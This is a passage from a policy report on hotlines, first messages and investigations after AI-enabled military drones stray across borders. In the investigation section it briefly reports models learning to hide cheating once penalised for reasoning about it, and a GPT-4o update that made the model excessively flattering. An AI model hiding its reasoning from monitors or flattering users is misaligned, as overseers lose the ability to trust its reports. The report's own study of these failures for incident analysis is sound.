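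Even with all the evidence, investigators may find that the human and the machine both failed. Shoker and colleagues give the example of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose collision off Singapore in 2017 killed ten sailors. New touchscreen controls and the crew's confusion about the settings both contributed. The official accident report appeared two years later, but a neighbouring state watching a drone on radar needs an answer in minutes.

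States may not agree on whether a weapon was acting by itself, since they define autonomy differently. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone used in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon, and security experts argued over the description. If the cause of an incident determined whether it counted, a government that preferred silence could always say that a human had been in charge.

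A rule based on effects is harder to dodge, because the neighbour can see a border crossing and will notice if no call comes. The owner can also comply without admitting to a software fault. Paragraph 17 already works roughly this way. Launch notices do too, since a launch counts whatever software the missile carries.

It has two weaknesses. When drones stray as often as they did over Estonia, a duty officer may receive several reports a night and stop reading them closely. The first call can also come too late, after the drone has crossed the border. States could address the second weakness by adding loss of control within an agreed distance of the border to the list of events. Only the owner can observe a loss of control, so the neighbour could not easily catch a failure to report it, but the owner can report it without knowing the cause.

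The near miss in the fourth row of the table is the best reason to ask about causes as well as effects. It does not show up on radar, but engineers can learn a lot from it. That information is not urgent, however. Governments could use effects to decide when to call, and exchange what they learn about causes at a meeting weeks later.

The channel that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 has no rule yet on which incidents count. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American summary, which refers to "SI incidents" (SI is short for super intelligence). Before the summit, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described a proposal covering AI incidents that threaten national security. An officer on watch could not confidently tell whether either phrase covers a stray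 drone.

### Text, voice and forged callers

A good line would carry both text and speech. Text is better for the first message because the recipient can forward it to an air defence command and copy the coordinates without mishearing them, and the sender can prepare and translate most of it beforehand. Speech is better for the questions that follow, such as whether the neighbour may shoot the drone down.

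Translation needs more planning than it usually gets. The American risk reduction centre works in English, Russian, German, French, Spanish and Italian, but not Chinese, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. H.R. 8086 would require at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and is proficient in technical arms control matters. Read literally, this requires someone with all three skills on every shift, and there can't be many such people. In 2023 the centre was trying out machine translation in case it needed more languages than it could staff. Machine translation should be good enough for fixed fields, but omitting a single "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence about intent.

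The recipient also has to be sure who is calling. In 2022 several European politicians held video calls with a fake mayor of Kyiv. Participants in the 2023 workshop expected forgeries that could respond in conversation and pause at the right moments. Someone who wanted to provoke a clash or cover a real attack could phone a duty officer in a general's voice and claim that the approaching drones were harmless.

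Steins proposes biometric checks, in which the device at each end would scan the sender before sending a message. Steins rates four methods by security, by how easily different states could adopt them, and by the risk of misuse. Fingerprints and voiceprints are the easiest to adopt. Fingerprints rate well overall, but voiceprints offer only medium security and carry a high risk of misuse. Iris scans offer high security and a low risk of misuse but are harder to introduce across borders.

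Checking officers' fingerprints would make it harder for an outsider to use the line, but the recipient would have to trust that the other side's device did the check. Few militaries will want to give a rival their officers' fingerprints so that it can do the check itself. Authenticating the equipment may be more important. A message that arrives over an encrypted link like the OSCE's Communications Network comes from the right government, whoever typed it. A duty officer who gets a surprising phone call can ask for confirmation over the written link, or hang up and call back on the listed number.

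Steins also suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". Codes would save time in accidents with AI weapons too, as long as both sides have agreed what each one means.

### Backup routes and CATALINK

The American centre has two backup facilities, and its lines to Russia run over both satellite links and undersea cables. This is a good minimum for any line, but a second route adds little protection if it shares a building or power supply with the first.

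Steins goes much further and proposes a global mesh network, in which many stations relay messages so that traffic can bypass damaged ones. It would combine satellite links, low-bandwidth relays and ground stations that can work without GPS or the internet. Hardened circuits would help it survive an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics and can come from a nuclear explosion or a special weapon. Existing hotlines would stay in use, with the mesh supporting them.

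The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that published Steins, runs CATALINK, an initiative to build a resilient global communications system for crises. The institute's *Reinvigorating Crisis Communications in an Era of Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that CATALINK held a workshop on nuclear crisis communications in Geneva in February 2026, and that the preparatory talk covered the need for secure links between leaders.

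The case for a system as robust as CATALINK is strong for nuclear crises, because a leader may need to make a call after the first explosions. A drone that strays in peacetime doesn't require that robustness. Jamming is a more realistic worry, since the electronic warfare that sends a drone off course could also disrupt radio links near the border, but it probably wouldn't affect an ordinary cable between two capitals. States therefore don't need to wait for CATALINK before they set up a line for AI weapons.

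### Test calls and exercises

Contact lists go out of date as people change jobs. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends that directory managers regularly ask states for updates or set a deadline for sending them. It also describes ping tests, in which managers send a message and measure how long each contact takes to respond. Only a few of the organisations that manage such directories ran these tests.

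The UN planned its first ping of the cyber directory for 10 June 2024. Most states took part, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*, and the UN's disarmament office scheduled a simulation exercise for early 2025. Participation doesn't show how quickly contacts respond, since a contact who replies the next morning still counts as taking part. For AI weapons, the slowest reply time at night would be a more useful measure.

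The OSCE's secretariat has more practice, having run its first communications check for the cyber network in 2016, according to an OSCE timeline. It now holds regular checks alongside annual meetings and study visits. Yet one aim in Cybil Portal's *Strengthening the work of the CBM 8 PoC crisis communication network* is to make the checks more frequent and wider in scope, so the project's planners presumably found the existing ones too rare or too narrow. The OSCE reported that participants at one annual meeting also discussed how to increase awareness of existing mechanisms, which matters because a contact can pass a ping test without knowing the procedure.

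The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoid much of this problem by using their line all the time. When Hammer visited, messages from Russia arrived in Washington every two hours, so staff would soon have noticed a broken link. Steins recommends such daily exchanges as a model for other lines. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

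A test message shows only that someone is at the desk. An exercise for AI weapons should follow a warning along the whole route, from an operator who has lost a drone to the neighbour's air defence officer, and time each step. The two sides could hold it at night without warning the duty officers. At least once, the drone's owner should have to call without knowing the cause of the loss, and a forged message should arrive partway through at least one exercise.

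### The 2023 workshop

The workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley laboratory hosted included people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. Crisis hotlines and incident sharing were the first two measures on the participants' list. They focused mainly on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, so much of their discussion applies to AI weapons only by analogy.

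They saw two uses for hotlines: finding out who or what had caused a military escalation, and making each side's red lines clear before anyone crossed them. They also cautioned that a hotline may work only if both sides have similar ideas of the risks and believe that talking reduces them. The refused call during the balloon crisis suggested that this could not be assumed. With three major military powers instead of two, one might also try to exploit crisis communication between the other two.

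Incident sharing is a slower process in which organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them, as airlines and hospitals do. Public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023 but consisted mostly of journalists' investigations. Participants suggested a similar database for international security incidents, and perhaps a body to coordinate responses, like the emergency teams that handle cyber attacks. They could not say which behaviour would count as an incident, why anyone would report it, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting commercial secrets and privacy. Other industries address this last problem with anonymous data and trusted third parties, but anonymity would be much harder to maintain for a military whose drone had crashed where a neighbouring country could film it.

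Four of the participants returned to the subject in March 2024 in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024). They now put more weight on what states could share before an accident, such as the results of tests that probe a model for weaknesses. They argued that states will join such arrangements only if they see the risks in the same way, and that shared test results could help them do so. Since then, the UN directory has opened and grown, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up a channel, but the workshop's question of what counts as an incident is still open.

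### When a line is ready

Before relying on a line for accidents with AI weapons, a government should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Did someone answer within a few minutes at the last several unannounced test calls, including at night and on a public holiday?
- Can the officer on duty send a first message without waiting for a minister?
- Can that officer reach the unit operating the weapon, and can the officer at the other end reach the air defence command?
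- Do both sides have the same written list of events to report, and can they apply it without knowing the cause?
- Have they already translated the sentences they are most likely to need?
- Can the recipient confirm where a message came from without relying on a familiar voice?
- Is there a second route that would survive the loss of the first?
- Have both sides practised the whole procedure in the past year, and fixed what went wrong?

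## What to tell the other side when a weapon fails

The officer who sends the first message usually knows where the drone was a minute ago but hardly anything about why it is there, and that is enough to start with. The officer who receives it has to decide whether to shoot the drone down and whether to treat its flight as an attack, so the first message needs only the facts that help with those decisions.

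Miotto writes that points of contact can pass on technical information about the failed weapon and political information about the state's intentions, but does not say what a first message should contain. CAP Drone Wiki's *Fly Away*, a checklist for civilian volunteers who fly drones for the US Civil Air Patrol, offers a simple model for the technical part. It covers a small drone that leaves its route and stops responding. The pilot writes down the drone's battery life, speed, altitude and heading, and keeps sending the command to return home. If the drone is heading for controlled airspace, the pilot calls air traffic control and passes on those details, without having to explain what went wrong.

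A military message must include more information, because the drone may be armed and the recipient may be a rival. The times below are estimates and assume that the unit has already prepared its answers.

| Item | How soon the owner knows it | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Type of drone | At once | Little, since the wreck would show it |
| Last position, with the time | At once | Where to look, if radar has missed the drone |
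| Course, speed and altitude | At once if the drone still transmits, otherwise an estimate | Little that radar would not show |
| Fuel, as remaining flight time | A minute or two | The drone's rough endurance |
| Armament | At once, from the loading record | What such drones carry on patrol |
| Whether contact is lost | A few minutes | That the radio link can fail, and perhaps where |
| What the drone will do next | At once if it has a fixed emergency route, perhaps never if software chooses the route | How to predict other drones of that type |
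| How to stop it safely | At once if the unit has a prepared answer | Possible weak points |
| That nobody ordered an attack | Minutes for the unit, perhaps an hour for the whole government | Nothing secret |
| That related flights have stopped | As soon as a commander orders it | A gap in surveillance |
| What the owner asks of the receiver | Before any incident | What the owner most wants to avoid |

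### Technical information

"We have lost contact" is an ambiguous message. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that a drone's radio link has an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries its status back. If only the uplink fails, the owner can't steer the drone but can still report its position every minute. If the downlink fails too, the owner has only a last known position, which becomes less useful as the drone flies on. The message should make clear which of these has happened.

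Many drones follow a preset procedure when the control link fails. Under the FAA notice, the procedure should include at least the route, the points where the drone will circle, its altitudes, how the people involved will communicate, and places where the operator can deliberately end the flight. The neighbouring country would benefit from having the same information, or at least from knowing where the drone will turn next.

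Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, measured how quickly air traffic controllers need this information when a drone loses its link. In simulations, the controllers learned the drone's new route either one or four minutes after it signalled the failure, and the drone turned onto that route two or four minutes later. The controllers could tolerate the four-minute wait but preferred one minute. They also wanted at least four minutes between learning the route and the turn. With only two, they often hadn't entered the new route in their system before the drone turned. An air defence officer also needs to know where the drone will go next, although deciding whether to fire is a different job from moving airliners out of the way.

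AI can make it harder to tell the other side where a failed weapon will go. A drone that chooses its own path around obstacles may have no fixed emergency route, or its software may wrongly register that it is already following one. The officer making the call should warn the neighbour that the drone may turn. If the officer predicts a straight course and the drone swings towards a city, the neighbour will probably think the officer lied.

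Advice on stopping the drone has to be specific. The neighbour needs to know whether the drone carries explosives, whether jamming would bring it down or make it less predictable, and how far to stay from the wreck. A unit can prepare a few lines of advice for each type of drone in advance, since working this out during an incident could take longer than the flight.

Sometimes the operators keep control throughout and can predict where the aircraft will come down. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a 2025 accident in which the crew remotely flew a Reaper for nearly ten minutes without power before a forced landing. A crew in that position could warn a neighbouring country roughly where to expect the aircraft. The United States then destroyed the drone, presumably to keep it out of other hands. An owner whose drone lands in a rival's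 territory should not do the same, because striking the wreck would violate the border again, this time deliberately.

### Political information

The most important thing to tell the other side is that nobody ordered an attack, but the officer sending the message has to be careful not to claim more than they know. The unit flying the drone can check its own orders within minutes, but it needs longer to find out whether another agency took over the flight or someone hacked the controls. "Our unit did not send this drone into your territory" is therefore a safe first sentence. The government can extend the statement to all its forces once headquarters has checked.

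Grounding other drones that run the same software makes the message more credible and can prevent a second accident, since they may fail in the same conditions. The officer should mention the halt only after a commander has ordered it. If a second drone crosses the border ten minutes after the officer says they are all grounded, the owner will be worse off than if the officer had not mentioned them.

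The request should be something the receiver can do immediately. "You may shoot it down, and we will not respond" tells an air defence crew what it can do and gives it less reason to fear retaliation, whereas "Please show restraint" gives it no instruction. A government has to decide beforehand whether it is willing to say this. It usually should be willing if the system is a reconnaissance drone over a rival's territory, because it has probably lost the drone anyway.

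### How much to disclose

Officers can leave the cause out of the first message, and they can often give the useful consequence of a fact without revealing the fact itself. From "It can fly for at most another 90 minutes", the neighbour learns how long to watch, but not the size of the tank or how much fuel the drone had at take-off. "Jamming may make it change course" warns the neighbour without describing the anti-jamming equipment. The neighbour will still learn something about the drone from these messages, but less than it would from examining the wreck.

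Armament is harder to report because an owner may not want to admit that its border patrols carry missiles. But if it calls an armed drone unarmed and the neighbour then finds a warhead, the neighbour has reason to doubt the rest of the message. If the officer cannot disclose what the drone carries, it is better to say "treat it as armed", which also protects the people who will approach the wreck.

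The halt in flights may be the most sensitive item to disclose, because the rival learns that part of the border is unwatched. The owner can limit the damage by naming only the sector and not promising how long the halt will last. It can also fill the gap with crewed aircraft, though it should tell the rival before they take off.

States have less to lose by explaining the cause of a failure in a final report than in a first call. A rival that learns of a navigation fault in the first call could exploit it immediately, but the information is much less useful after engineers have corrected the software.

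### The 1976 code words

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the wording of such messages in a September 1976 protocol, which is included in the US Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977). The protocol listed six kinds of nuclear emergency and gave each a short message made up of the code word ATOM and a number. Both sides already held the full text that each message stood for.

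Of the ATOM messages, ATOM 444 covered the situation closest to a stray AI weapon. A state could send it after a failed launch of a missile without a nuclear warhead, if the missile had flown or might fly beyond that state's territory in a direction the other side could misinterpret. In the full text, the sender described the event, said it wanted to prevent a misinterpretation of its actions, and ended with "Details follow". The text did not include the missile's type or the reason for the failure. ATOM 666 even let a state report a nuclear incident of its own that it could not yet explain.

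The codes saved time because both sides had agreed on the text of each one, so they needed no translation. Translating an official message from Moscow had previously taken about ten minutes. According to the Department of Defense, Washington could transmit an urgent message of two or three sentences within five minutes once the president had approved it during an emergency conference. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that the protocol took effect in March 1977 and may have stayed entirely secret for a long time. Rivals could therefore agree on a similar list for AI weapons without revealing to others how their weapons might fail.

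### A timed example

In this invented example, a reconnaissance drone goes out of control and crosses a border at 180 km/h. It is flying towards an air base 60 km inside the neighbouring country, so it will arrive in 20 minutes.

The weapon's operators need 3 minutes to detect the problem. In the slower version, the duty officer then spends 7 minutes getting permission to call and 4 minutes reaching the right person. In the faster version, the officer already has standing permission and needs only 1 minute to check that it applies. The call then connects in 2 minutes, on a line that the two sides test regularly.

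| | Permission during the incident | Permission in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Operators detect the problem | Minute 3 | Minute 3 |
| Officer may call | Minute 10 | Minute 4 |
| Warning reaches the neighbour | Minute 14 | Minute 6 |
| Distance left to the base | 18 km | 42 km |
| Time left | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |

Advance permission accounts for 6 of the 8 minutes saved. The faster connection accounts for the other 2.

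The neighbour has less usable time than the time left at the end suggests. Suppose the base's air defences have orders to fire when an intruder comes within 15 km, which this drone does at minute 15. The slower warning arrives at minute 14 and the faster one at minute 6. If the receiving officer needs four minutes to pass the warning on, only the faster one reaches the crew in time. A ten-minute translation would make both too late, since even the faster one would not be readable until minute 16.

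In general, the warning time is the distance divided by the speed, minus the time needed to detect the problem, get permission and connect. Over 60 km, the slower procedure gives some warning of anything that flies below about 257 km/h, and the faster one of anything below 600 km/h. If the operators lose control of this drone 30 km before the border and start the procedure then, they gain another 10 minutes.

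A cruise missile at 900 km/h covers the 60 km in 4 minutes. Even the faster warning arrives 2 minutes after the missile does, so the call can only influence the response to the strike. The officer should then reorder the message to say first whether more missiles are coming, because the other side will be looking for a second wave.

### Do machines act too fast for a telephone call?

One objection to hotlines for AI weapons is that machines act faster than people can phone each other. Machine speed is a serious concern, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists it, along with arms racing and miscalculation, among the ways AI could already be making humans more likely to go to war.

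For the drone in the example, the objection is mostly wrong. Its software may choose the wrong direction in a fraction of a second, but the drone still has to fly 60 km. Half of the slower call's 14 minutes is spent getting permission, a delay that doesn't depend on the software's speed and that governments can remove by signing an authorization in advance.

A call at minute 6 is too late to stop the missile's first strike, but it can still reach the other side's leaders before they decide whether to retaliate. Leaders who have just lost a hangar may take hours to make that decision, unless their response is also automatic.

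The objection is strongest where automated weapons on both sides can fire at each other. If one side's defences shoot at a drone and the other side's weapons immediately shoot at those defences, the two sides could exchange fire several times before anyone detects a problem at minute 3. The same applies to laser weapons and cyber attacks, which don't take 20 minutes to arrive. A hotline can help end such a fight but can't prevent it. States would need to build the delay into the weapons, for example by letting automated defences shoot down an intruder but requiring a person's order before anything fires across the border.

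Automation can also speed up the warning. The FAA's notice introduced a radar code, 7400, that some drones transmit automatically when they lose their link, so controllers can see the problem without a call. In the simulation by Thompson and colleagues, controllers strongly preferred receiving the new route automatically to getting it on paper or by voice. A military could have its control software send a prepared notice to the neighbour's duty desk as soon as a drone leaves its permitted area. Some alarms would be false, and someone could imitate the signal, so an officer should still follow up in person.

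### The first message and the first update

The recipient may act before reaching the end of the message, so the order matters. The sender should first say what happened and state its intent, then give whatever helps the recipient find the drone, and then make its request. The message should end with the time of the next one, so that the recipient doesn't mistake silence for evasion.

In the invented example, the drone crosses the border at 02:00 and the officer has permission in advance. This message reaches the neighbour at 02:06:

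> One of our reconnaissance drones crossed your border at 02:00 UTC and is out of our control. Our unit did not send it into your territory. It carries no weapons. At 02:04 it was 12 km inside your territory, flying east at 180 km/h at an altitude of 900 metres. It still sends us its position but does not respond to commands. It may turn. You may shoot it down, and we will not respond. We have stopped all our drone flights in this sector. We do not know the cause. We will send a new position at 02:10.

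With a prepared text, the officer has little to fill in but the numbers. The message takes less than a minute to read aloud.

The update should contain what has changed, and correct anything that was wrong:

> As of 02:10 UTC, the drone is 30 km inside your territory on the same course. If it does not turn, it will reach your air base at 02:20. It can fly for at most another 90 minutes. Its altitude is 700 metres, not 900 as we reported earlier. We cannot bring it down remotely. If you shoot it down, people should stay at least 100 metres from the wreck, because its battery may burn. We still do not know the cause. Our headquarters is checking whether anyone else gave the drone an order and will tell you the result by 03:00.

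When an officer sends new figures, they should point out the correction rather than hide it, because the neighbour's radar has probably measured the altitude already. If the officer promised an answer by 03:00 and headquarters still has none, the officer should call anyway and say so.

### Observed facts and suspected causes

Neither message calls the event a malfunction, because the operators have observed only that the drone crossed the border and doesn't respond. Malfunction, jamming and operator error are all suspicions about the cause. India first blamed a technical malfunction for the missile it accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022, and later had to correct that account.

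After a YFQ-42A crashed, General Atomics reported the known facts first and a cause later, so it had no early guess to retract. The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter jet that the company builds for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* reported that nobody was hurt and that test flights had paused, and called it premature to speculate on the circumstances. On 21 May, the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

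A company can tell the public that it is "premature to speculate" and stop there, but a government may have to answer a worried rival's next question. The officer can share a suspicion that would help the neighbour, such as jamming that may affect other aircraft nearby, as long as they label it as a suspicion. For instance, they could say, "We suspect jamming because two other drones lost satellite navigation at 01:55. We have not confirmed this."

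### What the records can show within minutes

Within minutes, operators can use whatever the drone has transmitted, the commands they sent and the flight plan they loaded to establish where the drone was, when it left its route and whether anyone in their unit told it to. They may spot a crude mistake, such as two swapped digits in a coordinate, but they will rarely learn why the navigation software made a wrong choice.

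The unit also has to protect the evidence while it is dealing with the drone. Operators who restart a control station may erase its temporary records. If engineers update the software the next morning, investigators may test a different version from the one used on the mission. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, notes that developers can update AI systems often and that some systems keep learning after deployment. The unit should copy the exact software version that was running, along with its settings, before anyone changes them.

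Much of the useful evidence exists only if someone decided before the flight to record it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which covers AI in general, suggests that organisations may need to monitor systems continuously to keep all the relevant logs. It also warns that investigators may not be able to trace what happened from the memory systems of AI agents, and that this is especially difficult in systems with several agents. A swarm of drones that divide tasks among themselves would presumably have the same problem.

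### Days

Over the following days, investigators can compare the operators' logs with radar tracks and records from other aircraft. If several aircraft lost satellite navigation at once, jamming becomes a more likely cause. Investigators can also feed the sensor data that the drone transmitted into a copy of its software and see whether the error happens again.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a useful way to organise this work. It is about AI agents that do things like browse the web and write software, so applying it to drones is an analogy. It groups the causes of an incident into the system itself, such as its training data; the context, such as misleading inputs; and what it calls cognitive errors, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. One accident can involve all three. For example, a drone films a snow-covered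 valley (context), its developers trained the software on few winter images (system), and the software mistakes the valley for a different one (cognitive error).

To test such explanations, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools it used, which for a drone would include its camera, satellite receiver and map. An ordinary flight log might record that the drone turned left at 01:58. A good decision record would also include the images the software used, the landmarks it identified, correctly or not, its confidence levels and the other routes it rejected.

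Some AI agents write out their reasoning before they act. Investigators can read this record, but it can mislead them. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating and found that this could teach the models to hide the behaviour. Investigators should treat written reasoning as a lead and check it against what the weapon did.

If the drone lost its downlink, the only full record is in the wreck. The owner can ask for the drone's memory unit back or propose that specialists from both sides copy it together. A rival will probably read it first either way, so the owner has reason to encrypt sensitive data before the drone flies near a border.

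### Months

The inquiry into the YFQ-42A crash took about six weeks, under favourable conditions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the aircraft came down in the California desert near an airport that General Atomics owns, and that the company and the Air Force investigated together. They found a wrong weight calculation in the autopilot, which Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes as newly designed. Engineers know how to check a weight calculation, but they may find it much harder to establish why a neural network confused two valleys, especially if the wreck is in another country.

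Older automated weapons were easier to investigate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that systems such as Aegis and the Patriot air defence missile follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output and engineers can trace why. With a trained model, engineers can often reproduce an error without being able to explain it, and even the developer may have to guess at the cause. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company could say only that a combination of training changes "may have played a part".

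Proving the cause to a rival is harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could distinguish two identical-looking missiles by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable test. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A final report should therefore give the tests that engineers ran and how often the error came back, without claiming certainty about the model's inner workings.

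Sometimes investigators find, after months of work, that the main causes lay outside the AI. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children, during a war in which the US military used AI to select targets on a large scale. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the central failures were that people had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that systems had not exchanged data. An early statement blaming or clearing the AI would have been a guess.

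### The final report

States have no common format for such reports. American and Chinese experts, in work summarised by CNAS, proposed that governments and international agencies consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" with military AI. Their agreement is encouraging, although they were not speaking for their governments. Some participants at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI hoped for a shared database of incidents, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*.

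For the invented drone, a final report three months later could read:

> Our drone crossed your border at 02:00 UTC, and you shot it down at 02:13. Our operator had loaded the correct route and gave no order to leave it. The navigation software probably mistook one snow-covered valley for another. We reproduced this error in 31 of 40 simulated flights. We think jamming is unlikely because we found no sign of it in the records of two other aircraft in the area. We still do not know why the drone stopped responding to commands. The answer may be in its memory unit, which we ask you to return. We have corrected the software, and in winter, drones of this type now stay at least 20 km from the border.

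A defence ministry would want to delete the sentence about snow. It could write "a navigation error that we can reproduce" instead and keep everything else. The neighbour would lose an interesting detail but would still learn what the owner had ruled out and how far from the border the drones will now fly.

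## How the receiving state judges a claim of malfunction

In the invented example, the officer who reads the 02:06 message cannot tell whether it is true. A state that had sent the drone deliberately, to photograph the air base or see how the defences react, would have good reason to send the same message, because a neighbour that believes the flight was an accident is less likely to retaliate.

The neighbour can still learn something from the message if states send such messages more often after accidents than after deliberate flights. How much it learns depends on what the owner includes and how much of it the neighbour can check.

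### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and is not bound by it. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing, such as two pilots agreeing which way to turn. Between rivals, "it was an accident" is much less credible, because the speaker benefits from being believed whether or not it is true.

A costly signal is one that a liar would lose more by sending than an honest speaker would. An honest owner that grounds every drone along the border loses a few days of surveillance, and it may want to ground them anyway until engineers find the fault. A state that was using the drones to spy would have to stop its campaign. Inviting the neighbour to shoot the drone down works similarly, because an honest owner has probably lost the drone already, whereas a spying state may want it back.

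A state that reports a malfunctioning drone can easily give its position and course, which the neighbour can check against its own radar. A state that is lying about the malfunction either gives false figures and risks being caught within minutes, or gives true ones and helps the neighbour find the drone.

The invitation to shoot down the drone is an imperfect test. A state may be glad to lose a drone, especially a cheap one, to learn which of the receiving state's radars switch on and how quickly its missiles launch. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) mentions a related tactic, in which one side forces an uncrewed system to react in order to study the reaction.

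The neighbour also can't verify the promise not to respond. CNAS lists a state's reaction to losing an uncrewed system among the things outsiders cannot readily check, because the reaction depends on intentions, which can change.

### An example in probabilities

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the neighbour thinks a border crossing is equally likely to be an accident or a probe, meaning a deliberate flight to test or observe its defences. Out of 200 crossings, it would expect 100 accidents and 100 probes.

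Owners issue a bare denial ("this was an accident") after 90 of the 100 accidents and 40 of the 100 probes. Of these 130 denials, 90 are true, so a neighbour that hears one should raise its estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to about 69%. Owners stay silent after the other 10 accidents and 60 probes, so a neighbour that hears nothing should lower its estimate to 10 in 70, or about 14%.

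Now suppose the owner also gives the drone's course and invites the neighbour to shoot it down. If owners send this full message after 80 of the accidents but only 5 of the probes, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to 80 in 85, or about 94%.

Silence changes the neighbour's belief more than a bare denial does, so an owner should call even if it expects the neighbour to doubt the call. Silence has this strong an effect only if the line works. If half of all denials never arrived, the neighbour would hear nothing after 55 of the accidents and 80 of the probes, and silence would lower the chance of an accident only to about 41%. Regular test calls help the neighbour interpret silence as well as denials, because they show whether the line is working.

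A bare denial can also count against the owner. Suppose the 80 honest owners who send the full message after an accident are among the 90 who deny an attack, and the 5 who send it after a probe are among the 40 who deny one. Then 10 accidents and 35 probes lead to a bare denial, so a neighbour that expected the full message and got only a denial should put the chance of an accident at 22%. Once two states have agreed on what a first message contains, an owner needs a good reason to leave anything out.

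An honest owner may have a reason not to report that its drone "crossed your border" in disputed waters, because doing so would accept the other state's view of where the border is. CNAS expects Beijing to regard an incident in the Taiwan Strait as having happened in Chinese space, whatever international law says, and Washington would not say that in a message. Rivals with such a dispute could agree to report coordinates without saying whose territory they are in.

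### The starting belief

Few neighbours of a rival would begin at 50%. The next table applies the same invented rates to other starting beliefs.

| Chance of an accident before any message | After silence | After a bare denial | After the full message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 64% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 80% |
| 50% | 14% | 69% | 94% |
| 80% | 40% | 90% | 98% |

A quicker way for the neighbour to calculate these figures is to multiply the starting odds of an accident by how many times more often the message follows accidents than probes. For the full message, that ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. A starting chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 16 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a chance of 80%.

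How sure the neighbour must be of an accident before holding back depends on how bad each mistake would be. If retaliating for an accident would be three times as bad as leaving a deliberate probe unanswered, the neighbour should hold back whenever the chance of an accident is above 25%. A neighbour that initially puts that chance at 10% would still retaliate after a bare denial, but not after the full message.

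If the crossing might be the start of a missile attack, waiting could be a worse mistake than striking. If waiting during a real attack were nine times as bad as striking after an accident, the neighbour would need to be more than 90% sure of an accident before it chose to wait. Even a neighbour that initially put the chance of an accident at 50% would need the full message to become that sure. CNAS argues that the United States and China face this kind of pressure at sea, because the navy that makes the first effective attack is likely to win.

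Sometimes an officer has only a starting belief to go on. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five incoming American nuclear missiles. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov distrusted the system and declared a false alarm instead of following procedure. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. An officer with more trust in the equipment or less trust in the Americans could have concluded from the same warning that the attack was real.

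### Repeated "accidents"

A state can easily believe that a neighbour lost one drone through a malfunction. By the fourth loss in the same place, it will wonder why the drones keep getting lost there.

Suppose the owner is either having accidents or running a series of probes, and each crossing after the first is five times as likely if it is running probes. A state that has decided to disguise its probes will send the same message every time, so the neighbour should count the message as evidence only once. Suppose also that the neighbour starts with a 50% chance that these are accidents. If the owner sends full messages, that chance is 94% after the first crossing, 76% after the second, 39% after the third and 11% after the fourth. If the owner sends only bare denials, the chance is 69% after the first crossing, then 31%, 8% and 2%.

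The factor of five is the weakest assumption here, because real accidents also come in clusters. If every drone of one type has the same fault in its navigation software, several may stray in one snowy week. Ukrainian drones entered Estonia 39 times, but the Estonians did not conclude that Ukraine meant it, because Ukraine was obviously aiming at Russia. A state would be less patient with a rival that had no such explanation.

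If the full message became known as a reliable way to calm a neighbour, more states would send it after deliberate probes. If they sent it after 40% of probes instead of 5%, it would raise a 50% starting chance of a malfunction to only 67%, slightly less than the bare denial did originally. The owner would then need to offer something still hard to fake, such as a long halt in flights that the neighbour can watch.

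### What the receiver can check without seeing the software

The neighbour can do a lot of checking from its own side of the border, some of it while the drone is still flying.

| Evidence | Fits an accident | Fits a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Radar track | The drone flies as the owner predicted | It circles over a base or drops below radar cover |
| Other units | Similar flights stop and nothing else moves | Jets or jammers become active at the same moment |
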